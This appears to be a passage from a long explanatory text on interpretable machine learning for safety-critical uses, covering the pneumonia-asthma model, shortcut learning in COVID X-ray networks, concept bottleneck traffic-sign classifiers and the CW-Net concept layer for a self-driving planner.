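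Supporters of end-to-end driving can fairly answer part of this argument by pointing out that the modular design made this particular fault possible, as well as easy to find. The system lost the woman's earlier positions because engineers had written a rule about what happens when a classification changes. A network without separate classification and prediction modules would have no such rule, although it could fail to track her for some other reason.

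Uber's engineers could have read the rule about crosswalks before the fatal crash. The company's operators regularly encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and their training covered this. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed this foreseeable risk. Readable steps help prevent harm only if someone examines them and acts on what they find. The ITF recommends explainable models partly to keep known risks from returning.

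### The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

In medicine, a model can harm patients for a long time without any single event prompting an investigation. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a near miss in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the mid-1990s, a US project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

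Another method made less accurate predictions but produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a member of the project recalls asking the doctors about this rule at the next meeting. They thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that was keeping these patients alive.

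The team knew several ways to correct the networks' handling of asthma, such as removing asthma from the inputs. It still chose logistic regression because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive prompt treatment, which could lead a network to rate them as safe to send home.

The researchers found the asthma rule in a readable model and inferred that neural networks trained on the same data must have learned it too, though nobody had seen it inside one. The inference is plausible, but it also implies that a hospital could use a readable model to look for misleading patterns in its data and then deploy a different model. However, a more accurate network may have picked up harmful patterns that the simpler model missed.

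Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with a more accurate type of readable model, which they trained and tested on data from 14,199 patients. It adds up separate contributions to a risk score:

risk score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ depends on one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ depends on a pair of features. The score is the log-odds of death, which a standard formula converts into a probability. A person can inspect each one-feature term as a graph and each two-feature term as a coloured grid. The model had 56 terms in all.

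The model again learned that asthma lowered the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to be protective, perhaps for the same reason, and the 1990s team had not noticed either pattern. The strange shape of the heart rate graph led the researchers to discover that the data set recorded normal heart rates as zero. An expert can delete a suspect term or redraw its graph without retraining the model.

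Such a repair would probably lower the model's score on the usual accuracy test. The patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so a model that treats asthma as dangerous would predict their deaths slightly less accurately. The data also contain little evidence of what would happen to patients with asthma who were sent home. The expert has to judge that from medical knowledge, and could be wrong.

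### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to find out what they relied on. The X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came mostly from figures in scientific papers, and those of patients without it came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that this lets a system "learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

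The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Heat maps often highlighted the edges of the image and the small markers that show radiologists which side of the body is which. These markers differed in style between the two sources.

The researchers then tested whether the markers affected the network's predictions by swapping them between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the image without COVID-19 and fell by a factor of about 280 for the other. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, at most a handful had as large an effect.

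Testing at another hospital can miss such shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex in images from new hospitals. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network can score well at both by using sex as a clue. Other shortcuts are hard to see even with a heat map because they are properties of the whole image. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray can serve as shortcuts of this kind.

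Newer medical models face a related problem. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, examined tests for models that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Every patient in one widely cited test also appeared in a training set that other developers use. The test's own training set shared no patients with it, but every test patient came from an institution that had also supplied training slides. Slides from the same institution share traces of its staining and scanning, which the researchers could detect in the numbers that the models compute from each slide. A published model also scored higher on the overlapping cases than on clean ones.

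This audit covered research benchmarks, so it does not show that any tool in clinical use relies on such traces. The researchers found the overlap by matching slide and patient identity codes, which did not require understanding any model's reasoning. The audit therefore supports the critics' demand for better testing at least as much as the demand for readable models.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

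The COVID-19 researchers learned something important by applying heat maps to a black box, but Rudin considers such explanations unfit for high-stakes decisions, partly because some will be wrong. If a clinician explains a black box's predictions with a simple model that matches them for 90% of patients, the explanation will be wrong for the other 10%, and the clinician cannot tell whether a given patient is among them.

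A separate explanation can also fail, so when a result looks wrong, the hospital has to work out whether the fault is in the network or the explanation. Rudin adds that people often know things that are missing from the model's data. A clinician who learns that a patient has just stopped taking a medicine can check whether a readable score already accounts for that, but has little basis for adjusting the output of a black box.

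Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, distinguish between explaining a judgement and justifying it. A heat map of a breast scan may correctly show which area led a network to rate the patient as high-risk. But a doctor who disagrees with the rating still has little reason to accept it, because the map does not show why the area should be considered dangerous.

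These objections are strongest when someone has to act on a single explanation. An auditor has more time and can treat an explanation as a lead to test, as the COVID-19 researchers did when they swapped the markers. If the lead is false, the auditor has wasted only an experiment. Auditors should be much more careful about a reassuring heat map, because it may not show a fault that exists.

Rudin's alternative works only if developers can build a readable model that is accurate enough, and she thinks readability often need not reduce accuracy. People must also be able to recognise a bad step. Doctors could do that with the asthma rule. They would find it harder if a model's "cloudy lung" step depended partly on the image's contrast, because the step would still look medically sensible.

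### Whether proof of results is enough

According to Hatherley and colleagues, who disagree with him, the philosopher Alex London argues that medicine should not put interpretability ahead of accuracy. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and that they still do not fully understand how lithium stabilises mood. In his view, patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because, if a hospital chooses a less accurate diagnostic model so that people can read it, some patients will suffer from errors that the more accurate model would have avoided.

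A convincing mechanism can also mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because it seemed obvious that removing more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

People who share London's view can argue that the asthma model correctly predicted who would die under the care hospitals already gave, and that the error would have been to use that prediction to decide who should get the care. Caruana (2022) partly agrees in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. He considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to guide treatment decisions.

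People still disagree about how a hospital would discover the problem. Developers might notice it by thinking carefully about what their data measure. A clinical trial might also reveal it, but only after the model had sent some patients with asthma home. Researchers on the 1990s project hoped to run a trial but judged the neural networks too risky to include. The readable rule helped them decide what was safe to try on patients, but they would still have needed a trial to show that the chosen model helped patients.

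Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate model does not necessarily benefit patients. Clinicians may ignore or misinterpret a system they cannot understand, so a less accurate but readable system could lead to better health. In a study Hatherley and colleagues cite, some pathologists wanted AI only to point out suspicious areas and did not need it to be very accurate. This is a good argument against choosing a model by its accuracy score, but it is weaker against London's broader position, because a trial can measure what happens to patients when clinicians use each system. If the readable system produced better results, someone who cares only about outcomes should choose it too.

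A more serious weakness of the comparison with drugs is that a network's performance can change with the scanner, the patients or the next software update, while an aspirin tablet stays the same when another hospital buys it. Outcome testing is enough only if the trial covers the decision the model will influence, in conditions close to actual use, and the developer keeps checking the results as those conditions change. Regulators could require all of this, but it is much more demanding than getting a high score on stored images.

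Driving is harder still, because the most serious failures are rare and depend on unusual combinations of events. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. According to the NTSB, they had been involved in 37 crashes and incidents across all test locations over the previous 18 months, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car. Little in this record suggested that the system could not predict the path of someone wheeling a bicycle across the road. A staged test of that situation could have revealed the fault, but someone would have had to think of it, and reading the written rules for predicting pedestrians' paths was a good way to do so.

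## Specifying and building a concept model: a traffic-sign classifier step by step

Traffic signs are a good first case for a readable model because their designers gave each one a distinct combination of colour, shape and symbol. Costa de Araujo and colleagues built a concept bottleneck model that classifies German signs, and published their code. Their procedure starts with a road hazard and ends with a ranking of the model's failures.

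### From a hazard to a list of concepts

The classifier is part of a system that drives on motorways and hands control back to the driver at roadworks, which it recognises by the roadwork sign. If the classifier misses the sign, the system does not ask the driver to take over, and the car enters the roadworks still driving itself. A false alarm interrupts the driver unnecessarily, but the researchers treat a missed sign as the critical error.

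The builder then describes every sign the classifier may encounter. The researchers used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of photographs of 43 types of sign. They needed 43 concepts to describe the signs, which matches the number of sign types only by coincidence, and sorted the concepts into five groups. *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models* (Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues, 2024) gives a full list of concepts for the same signs, also with 43 entries.

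| Group | Number of concepts | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Main colour | 4 | White, red, blue, yellow |
| Border colour | 2 | White, red |
| Shape | 4 | Round, triangular, square, octagonal |
| Number | 8 | The digits 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8 |
| Symbol | 25 | Construction site, bicycle, ice, diagonal stripes, various arrows and others |

The list serves as a specification. It explicitly defines a roadwork sign as white and triangular, with a red border, a construction-site symbol and no digits. The developer of an ordinary network defines the sign only by supplying photographs of it.

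### From one requirement to several

The system's safety requirement is that "roadwork signs shall be detected". To make it testable, the researchers set a minimum recall and a minimum precision, requirements that would suit any classifier. Recall is the share of real roadwork signs that the model labels as roadwork signs, and precision is the share of signs with that label that really are roadwork signs.

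A concept model allows four more requirements, one for each concept in a roadwork sign. In photographs of these signs, the model must detect the white colour, the red border, the triangle and the construction-site symbol, each with a recall of at least θ. If the model misses too many roadwork signs, an engineer can then see which concept it fails to detect.

The researchers leave θ open, so a builder still needs a number that follows from the hazard. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives one for a system that warns pilots of No Entry signs while an aircraft is taxiing. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The system gets 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms the sign if it detects it in at least 6 of them, so it fails if it misses the sign in 7 or more. If it misses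 the sign in any one image with probability p, and the images are independent, then:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

This reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai requires p to be at most 0.1, which means a recall of at least 0.9 per image.

The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. Snow on a sign would hide it in all 12 images. If misses always occurred together, a system that just met the requirement would miss 1 sign in 10. The target also relies on the pilot looking out for signs. A driver who has handed over control may not be, so the motorway system would probably need a stricter target.

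The thresholds for the concepts also need to be higher than the one for the sign. Suppose the model recognises a roadwork sign only if it detects all four concepts, and that its errors on them are independent. With a recall of 0.9 for each concept, it would recognise only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the signs. To recognise 90%, it would need a recall of about 0.974 for each.

### Labelling and training

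The researchers recorded which of the 43 concepts belong to each of the 43 sign types and gave every photograph of a type the same labels. This took 43 × 43 = 1,849 yes-or-no entries. Labelling each photograph separately would have taken 543,090 entries for the 12,630 test photographs alone.

They then trained the two halves in sequence:

1. They scaled every photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and set aside 20% of the training photographs for validation.
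2. They took an image network that already had general training, EfficientNet V2, and trained it for up to 20 passes through the data to output a probability for each concept.
3. They turned the probabilities into hard values, with a threshold of 0.5, to prevent leakage.
4. They trained a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units to name the sign from these 43 zeros and ones.
5. They ran the experiment 50 times with different random starting values, and compared the results with those of an ordinary network of the same architecture as the concept predictor.

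The label predictor is harder to interpret than a linear one because no single weight shows a concept's effect. But an engineer can run it on any combination of concepts and see which sign it predicts.

Even that small network may be unnecessary for traffic signs. Heidemann and colleagues chose the sign type whose list was closest to the predicted concepts, a rule that a person can check by hand. The rule was 97.66% accurate with soft values, better than the two trained methods they compared it with, and 96.01% accurate with hard values, slightly worse than both.

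### Results over 50 runs

| Measure | Concept model, average | Ordinary network, average | Concept model, best | Ordinary network, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.34% | 99.06% | 98.15% | 99.55% |
| Precision | 96.70% | 98.66% | 97.42% | 99.25% |
| Recall | 95.72% | 98.63% | 97.56% | 99.29% |

The concept model mislabelled 2.66% of the test photographs and the ordinary network 0.94%, so it made almost three times as many errors, about 336 against 119. Precision and recall are averages over the sign types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. For roadwork signs alone, the concept model's average recall was about 2 percentage points lower.

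This readable model was clearly less accurate, though researchers disagree about whether such models have to be. Costa de Araujo and colleagues blame the hard values and a design they had not yet refined. They note that their best concept model missed only one roadwork sign, and suggest that fine-tuning could close much of the gap. However, they chose the best of the 50 runs by its score on the test photographs, so part of its advantage may be luck that would not carry over to new photographs.

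### Right labels from wrong concepts

The researchers also checked whether the concepts and the label were right in each photograph, counting the concepts as right only if all 43 were. The figures add up to an accuracy of 97.74%, so they come from a run somewhat better than average.

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Label right** | 12,288 | 57 |
| **Label wrong** | 0 | 285 |

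The 57 photographs count as successes in an accuracy test, but an auditor should examine them as errors. One shows the sign that ends an 80 km/h limit, which has diagonal stripes and no red border. The model detected a red border, perhaps because of the dark background, and still named the sign correctly. Its description differed by one concept from the correct sign and by one from the sign that imposes an 80 km/h limit. If the model had also missed the stripes, its description would have matched the sign that imposes the limit exactly.

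In these 57 cases the concepts determined the label, so the explanation is faithful to the model, but it misdescribes the sign. An investigator who relied on the log would wrongly believe that the sign had a red border. The 57 cases make up a sixth of the 342 photographs with a concept error. This may partly be a strength, because signs differ in several ways and the label predictor can tolerate some mistakes. The auditor has to check which concepts were wrong and which dangerous sign the description was close to.

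The zero shows only that the label predictor learned a lookup table. Every photograph of a given sign type has the same concept labels, so whenever the concept predictor gets them all right, the label predictor receives the same list of 43 numbers. It needs to memorise just 43 such lists, one per sign type. If it got one wrong, it would mislabel every correctly described photograph of that type. The zero is not evidence that the concept predictor recognises a construction-site symbol from the part of the image that shows it.

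In medicine the same cell would be more informative. Two patients can have the same recorded findings but different diagnoses, so a model can get every finding right and the diagnosis wrong. Many such cases would suggest that the list of findings omits one that doctors use or describes one too coarsely.

### Rules for checking concepts on the road

Nobody can compare the predicted concepts with the true ones while the car is driving, but software can check whether they make sense together. The researchers propose five rules:

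- exactly one main colour;
- exactly one shape;
- at most one border colour;
- at most three digits;
- at most three symbols.

If a prediction breaks a rule, the system can flag it instead of acting on the label. The rules give mixed results on the four errors that the researchers illustrate.

| True sign | Predicted sign | Wrong concepts | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority road | No entry | 3 | No main colour and no shape |
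| Beware of ice or snow | Keep right | 7 | None |
| End of 80 km/h limit | End of 80 km/h limit | 1 | None |
| Roadwork | Yield | 1 | None |

The rules catch impossible descriptions but not a plausible description of the wrong sign. When the model failed to detect the construction-site symbol, its description was reduced to a white triangle with a red border, which is exactly how the list describes a Yield sign. The rules therefore miss this error, which the system was supposed to avoid.

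A builder could instead require the concepts to match one of the 43 sign types exactly. This check would almost certainly have flagged all 57 cases where the label was right but the concepts were wrong, because if the concepts had exactly matched another sign, the label predictor would have named that sign. The missed roadwork sign would still have passed.

The builder can also put the rules into the model itself. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) treats colour as a single choice, so a higher probability for red lowers the probability for blue. This helps accuracy, but it also removes a warning signal, because a model that has to choose one shape will do so even when the sign is barely visible. The builder would therefore have to check how confident the choice was.

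*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes a system, tested on the same German signs, that checks for unfamiliar input with a statistical test instead of concepts. If the result is below a threshold such as 0.01, the system switches to a safer driving mode. This kind of test might catch the ice sign, whose photograph was badly degraded, even though the predicted concepts were consistent. An engineer would learn less from the alarm, because it would not show which feature of the sign the model got wrong.

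### Ranking the failures

After testing, engineers have to decide which failures to investigate first. Costa de Araujo and colleagues rank them by Hamming distance, the number of concepts whose predicted value differs from the true one:

h = Σ |cᵢ − ĉᵢ|, for i from 1 to 43

Here cᵢ is the true value of a concept and ĉᵢ the predicted one. The ice sign has a distance of 7 because the model missed all four of the sign's concepts and detected three that were not there. The researchers found that the photograph's poor quality could explain the error. Ranking images by distance is a quick way to find such photographs in a large data set.

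The distance measures how badly the model misread the sign, not how dangerous the mistake is, although the researchers present it as a measure of severity. The missed roadwork sign has a distance of 1, the lowest possible for any concept error, so it would rank last.

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) rates the consequences of mistaking one sign for another in the German collection as 0 (no safety risk), 1 (a minor effect) or 2 (a possible serious accident). Reading a 30 km/h limit as 80 km/h gets a 2, although the two signs differ by only one digit. The best single network made about 118 errors on 6,315 photographs, but only 17 of these errors were severe and 27 minor.

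The severity scores in such a table depend on its makers' judgement. Gao and colleagues give a 0 to mistaking a stop sign for a general danger sign, which is hard to accept for a car approaching a junction. The right score also depends on what the system does with the label. For the motorway system, missing any roadwork sign should get the highest severity. A builder could rank failures by severity, then use the predicted concepts to find out what went wrong.

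### Who names and labels the concepts

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, separates two tasks that builders often confuse: deciding which concepts to use and what they mean, and connecting each concept to patterns in the data. Builders can work from the top down, as in the traffic-sign study, by naming concepts and then training a model to detect them. They can also work from the bottom up, by finding recurring patterns in the data and then naming them.

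The top-down approach suits a safety requirement because engineers can derive the concepts from the hazard before they train anything. It works only if someone can list those concepts, which Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge would be much harder for pedestrians, whose defining features are subtle.

*AnyBottle* (2026) automates the bottom-up approach. The method collects candidate concepts from the internal values of a network and adds those that bring a simple model's predictions closer to those of an existing "teacher" model. It stops when the concepts account for the teacher's outputs, and software then names them. This requires no concept labels and produces a short list. However, because the method selects concepts for agreement with the teacher rather than correctness, it copies any shortcut the teacher uses. If the teacher recognised roadwork signs partly by their background,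 the list could include a background concept, which an auditor might spot if the software had named it accurately.

Developers must also choose whether to label concepts once per sign type or separately for each photograph. Labelling by sign type takes little work and keeps labels consistent, but the labels describe the sign's design rather than what the camera can see. A snow-covered symbol is still labelled as present, so training rewards the concept predictor for predicting it from the rest of the image. Labelling each photograph would avoid this but take far more work.

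Builders of medical models usually have to label the concepts in each image separately, because two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different findings. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, note that a data set with m concepts costs m times as much to annotate. They also found problems in the data sets researchers use most. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, some findings have no value because the radiologist's report did not mention them.

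Wrong labels also make the finished model harder to correct. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports the effects of randomly flipping between 10% and 40% of the concept labels before training. With the usual training method, interventions generally became much less useful. A different training objective made the models more resistant to the wrong labels. Real labelling errors may be worse than random ones, since a wrong entry in a table of sign types affects every photograph of that type.

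Builders can save money by having a vision-language model, which relates images to text, label the concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares these labels with those of experts. It concludes that the machine labels are not yet accurate enough to replace expert labels and that they also increase leakage on some data sets. Debole and colleagues have experts label a small share of the images, then use a statistical method to spread those labels to images that the vision-language model represents as similar. With expert labels on as little as 1% of the data, the concepts were more accurate than with machine labels alone. A hospital that cannot pay radiologists to label every scan might be able to afford this method.

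### When the list is incomplete

A concept list can distinguish every sign and still be unsafe, as when the model took a roadwork sign for a Yield sign. Heidemann and colleagues compared the lists for all the triangular signs before training a model. Most warning signs differed from Yield by only one concept, the symbol, so missing the symbol was enough to cause the confusion. The list left out the obvious difference that the triangle on a Yield sign points down.

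They replaced "triangular" with two concepts, one for triangles pointing up and one for triangles pointing down. This raised the distance between Yield and most warning signs from 1 to 3. When they then introduced random errors into the true concept values, the accuracy for Yield fell much less than with the original list.

With the new list, if the model missed the symbol on a roadwork sign, it would detect an upward triangle without a symbol. No sign in the collection matches that combination, so the model would no longer mistake the sign for a Yield sign. A builder could add a rule to flag the combination, and the system could at least treat the sign as an unknown warning. The repair takes almost no work because it only requires changing the concept table and retraining the shape detectors.

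Heidemann and colleagues made further repairs easier by training a separate network for each concept. They improved four weak concepts by adding photographs from African, Arabic and Belgian collections, without labelling the other concepts in those photographs. Overall accuracy rose only from 97.66% to 97.83%, but an engineer could use the same method to improve recognition of one safety-critical symbol without affecting the others.

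A concept list can also omit something the model needs. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with pictures of two types of fictional robot, where the type depends partly on whether the feet are pointed or flat. The robots have ten foot designs, but the training pictures showed only six, so a person listing concepts from those pictures would name only those six. For a robot with one of the other four designs, all six foot concepts are false, so the model cannot tell whether its feet are pointed or flat.

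The researchers then corrected every listed concept. The model correctly classified 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet and 92% of the rest. With a complete list, the figures were 91% and 93%. Three other designs, which pass extra information from the image to the label predictor, did not make up for the incomplete list either. After full correction, none was more accurate than an ordinary network. A radiologist would have the same difficulty with a finding missing from a medical model's list, because there would be no value to correct.

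Concept lists that software wrote or labelled did even worse. When a language model chose the concepts, correcting all the concept predictions reduced accuracy from 73% to 64%. When people chose the concepts but a vision-language model labelled them, the same correction reduced accuracy from 72% to 54%. Rounding the model's own predictions to yes or no, without correcting them, caused a similar drop. The label predictor had relied on information leaked through the exact probabilities, and any correction removed that information.

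*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) attributes more of the problem to incomplete concept lists. In its experiments with bird photographs, some models that allow leakage did not benefit from corrections when the list was incomplete. With all 112 concepts they did, though some only slightly. A builder who finds that corrections do not help should therefore check the list before replacing the model.

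But adding too many concepts makes a model harder to read. *ReCBM* (2026) describes a way to find a smaller set that is still sufficient. The method favours concepts that matter for the task and that the model cannot easily infer from the others. It accepts a set if the model predicts both the concepts and the labels at least as well as with the full list. This could remove concepts that a safety engineer might want to keep. In the German collection only the stop sign is octagonal, so a method like this might drop the shape because the word "stop" already identifies the sign. The engineer might still want the shape because it remains visible when dirt covers the word.

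A missing concept is harder to notice when nobody has thought of it. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for contradictions among the known concepts as signs of a missing one. In their example, someone who believes that the Earth is flat describes every place by its distances from the North and South Poles, and expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. A diver descending into the ocean gets closer to both poles at once, which this person cannot explain without the concept of depth.

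To detect such cases, the researchers extract unnamed features from a network's internal values and search for one whose relations to two known concepts conflict with the relation between those concepts. In 50 simulations of a round world and 50 of a flat one, their score was significantly higher for the round world, but only when they weighted each feature by its influence on the prediction. A high score is a reason to look for a missing concept, but someone who knows the subject has to identify it.

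## Making a self-driving planner show the concepts it acts on

The traffic-sign classifier's concepts were chosen before it was trained. A company whose planner already drives well would usually rather make that network readable than train a new one. It has four main options, which differ in whether the readable part determines the car's path.

| Method | What a person can read | Does it determine the path? |
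|---|---|---|
| Insert a concept layer | Probabilities of named situations | Yes, because the planner ranks the possible paths by these alone |
| Search the network's internal values | Features that people name afterwards | Only if the developer routes the calculation through them |
| Train readable outputs alongside the path | Objects, road layout, distances | Usually not |
| Generate reasons in words | Sentences about the scene and the manoeuvre | Partly in some models, hardly at all in others |

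### Replacing a planner's final layer

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional developed the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which inserts a concept layer into a planner, and tested it on a real car. The work appeared in *Nature* in September 2026, after a preprint by Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*.

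The planner is a neural network inside a modular system, so it is not an end-to-end driving model. It receives a description of the scene from the perception module, including road users, the map and the route. It then works in four steps:

1. A scene encoder, H, condenses the description into a list of numbers, h.
2. A generator, G, proposes k candidate paths, τ₁ to τₖ.
3. A second encoder, E, combines h with each candidate and returns a list of numbers, zᵢ.
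4. A reward layer, R, turns each zᵢ into a single reward, which is higher the more the path resembles human driving.

The car follows the candidate with the highest reward:

τ̂ = τⱼ, where j = argmaxᵢ R(E(h, τᵢ))

The team had trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving. To make it readable, they removed R and put two new layers in its place. The first is a concept classifier, C, which turns zᵢ into probabilities for situations such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second is a new reward layer, R′, which receives only those probabilities:

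τ̂ = τⱼ, where j = argmaxᵢ R′(C(E(h, τᵢ)))

The team keeps H, G and E frozen and trains C and R′ together. C learns to predict the labelled scene type, and R′ learns to prefer the path the original planner chose. While the car drives, a screen shows the concept probabilities for the chosen path.

The concepts therefore determine which candidate the planner picks, but they don't affect which candidates G proposes. If G never proposed a path around a parked van, the car would wait behind it, and the screen would not show that an option was missing.

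In simulations on nuPlan, a large public driving benchmark, CW-Net's scores differed from the original planner's by less than 1% on every measure. Tomov (2026), a senior author of the study, gives the same limit for the published version in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, an article for Motional. The original planner was competitive with the best entries in the nuPlan challenge but somewhat weak at starting from a standstill. Tomov describes it as an earlier experimental planner with notable gaps.

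The concept predictions were much less accurate. In the 2024 preprint, the classifier's average precision was 23%, so more than three-quarters of the concepts it reported were absent according to the labels. Average recall was 77%, accuracy 54% and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, 0.31.

Some of these errors may come from the labels. The preprint seems to describe one label per scene, in which case a car that was both near a cyclist and approaching a stopped vehicle would have got only one of the two labels. A classifier that correctly reported both would have lost precision. The published version should have less of this problem, because the team trained it on 130 million examples with several labelled concepts in each scene, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. It still makes some classification errors, which The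 Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* says appear in the supplement to the *Nature* article.

### Three tests with a safety driver

The team then tried CW-Net on closed courses with an experienced safety driver at the wheel, and later ran an online user study. In each of three situations, the safety driver had a plausible but wrong idea of why the car stopped.

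The car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone, and the driver assumed that the zone was the reason. But the screen showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle". After the driver steered the car farther from some parked vehicles and switched self-driving back on, the probability fell and the car drove off.

This is decent evidence that the parked vehicles were the cause, although moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else. It doesn't show that the concept made the car stop, because the team tested a variant of CW-Net in which the concepts run parallel to the planner and have no effect on the path. The driver still benefited from the readout, though it was only correlated with the planner's behaviour.

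At another location, the car always stopped next to a traffic cone, and the driver thought the cone was the cause. The probability of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, though the road ahead was empty. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with almost the same pattern of speed and concept probability.

That ruled out the cone. To confirm that the concept was responsible, an engineer could use a concept intervention, setting "approaching stopped vehicle" to a low value for every candidate path and checking whether the planner still stopped. Even then, the engineer would not know why the planner had detected a stopped vehicle on an empty road. As Kenny and colleagues acknowledge, CW-Net can show that a scene resembles training scenes with a certain label, but not how it resembles them.

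In the last test, the car approached a cyclist and stopped safely every time, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. The team later found that the perception module had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car.

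Of the three, this is the best argument for CW-Net, because a test of behaviour alone would have counted all these stops as successes. However, the low reading could also have meant that the planner took account of the cyclist but the concept classifier failed to recognise it. The driver was right to be careful either way, but the team needed further analysis to find out which explanation was correct.

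Two simpler checks would also have exposed the fault. One is a log of which system applied the brakes, which requires no concept layer. The other is comparing the concept list with the planner's inputs before the first drive, since a planner cannot recognise "close to cyclist" without usable information about cyclists. Kenny and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained too few scenes with cyclists, but more scenes would not have helped a planner that lacked this information.

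### How driving can stay the same when the concepts are wrong

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because R′ computes the rewards from the concepts alone. Tomov makes the stronger claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. The cyclist test is a counterexample, since the backup system braked and no concept was involved.

For the planner's own choices, the claim is true in a narrow sense. In the main version of CW-Net, the concept values are the only route from the scene to the reward, so if every candidate had the same concept values, every candidate would get the same reward. This is an advantage over a heat map. But the design doesn't guarantee that the concept with the high percentage is the reason for the manoeuvre, or that its name describes what the planner responded to, and a person reading the screen will assume both.

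A toy example shows how a planner can get its concepts wrong and still drive the same way. Suppose the planner has two candidate paths and one concept, and R′ multiplies the concept's probability by 10. The road ahead is empty, but the original planner prefers to stop, perhaps for a red light.

| Candidate path | Original reward | Probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
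| Drive on | 1 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| Stop | 3 | 0.70 | 7.0 |

Both probabilities are above 0.5, so a test of concept accuracy would record an error whichever path the planner chose. The planner still makes the same choice as before, because R′ only needs the concept values to rank the candidates correctly, and the difference between 0.55 and 0.70 is enough for that.

Another difficulty in the example is that the labels describe types of scene, while the planner has to choose between paths within one scene. If C reproduced a label such as "approaching stopped vehicle" perfectly and gave every candidate path the same value, R′ could not use it to choose between them. Some concepts can reasonably differ between paths, because one path may pass closer to a cyclist than another. But the labels do not define most of the differences that decide the manoeuvre. Joint training lets C use these differences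 for whatever helps R′ copy the original planner, which is a form of leakage.

Measurements on simpler tasks suggest that this problem can occur in practice. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested the CW-Net design in a flight simulator where one aircraft follows another. Julie Shah of MIT is a senior author of both this study and the original one. The model had four concepts in two pairs, "lead pursuit" or "lag pursuit" and "climb" or "dive", and exactly one of each pair always applied.

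The researchers compared situations that differed in only one pair of concepts. For instance, the aircraft might be climbing in one and diving in the other, with lead pursuit in both. They then swapped the concept values between the two situations, one group at a time, and recorded how far each swap moved the controls. Lag pursuit is absent from both situations, so swapping its value should not move the controls. If it does, the value must encode something besides whether lag pursuit is present.

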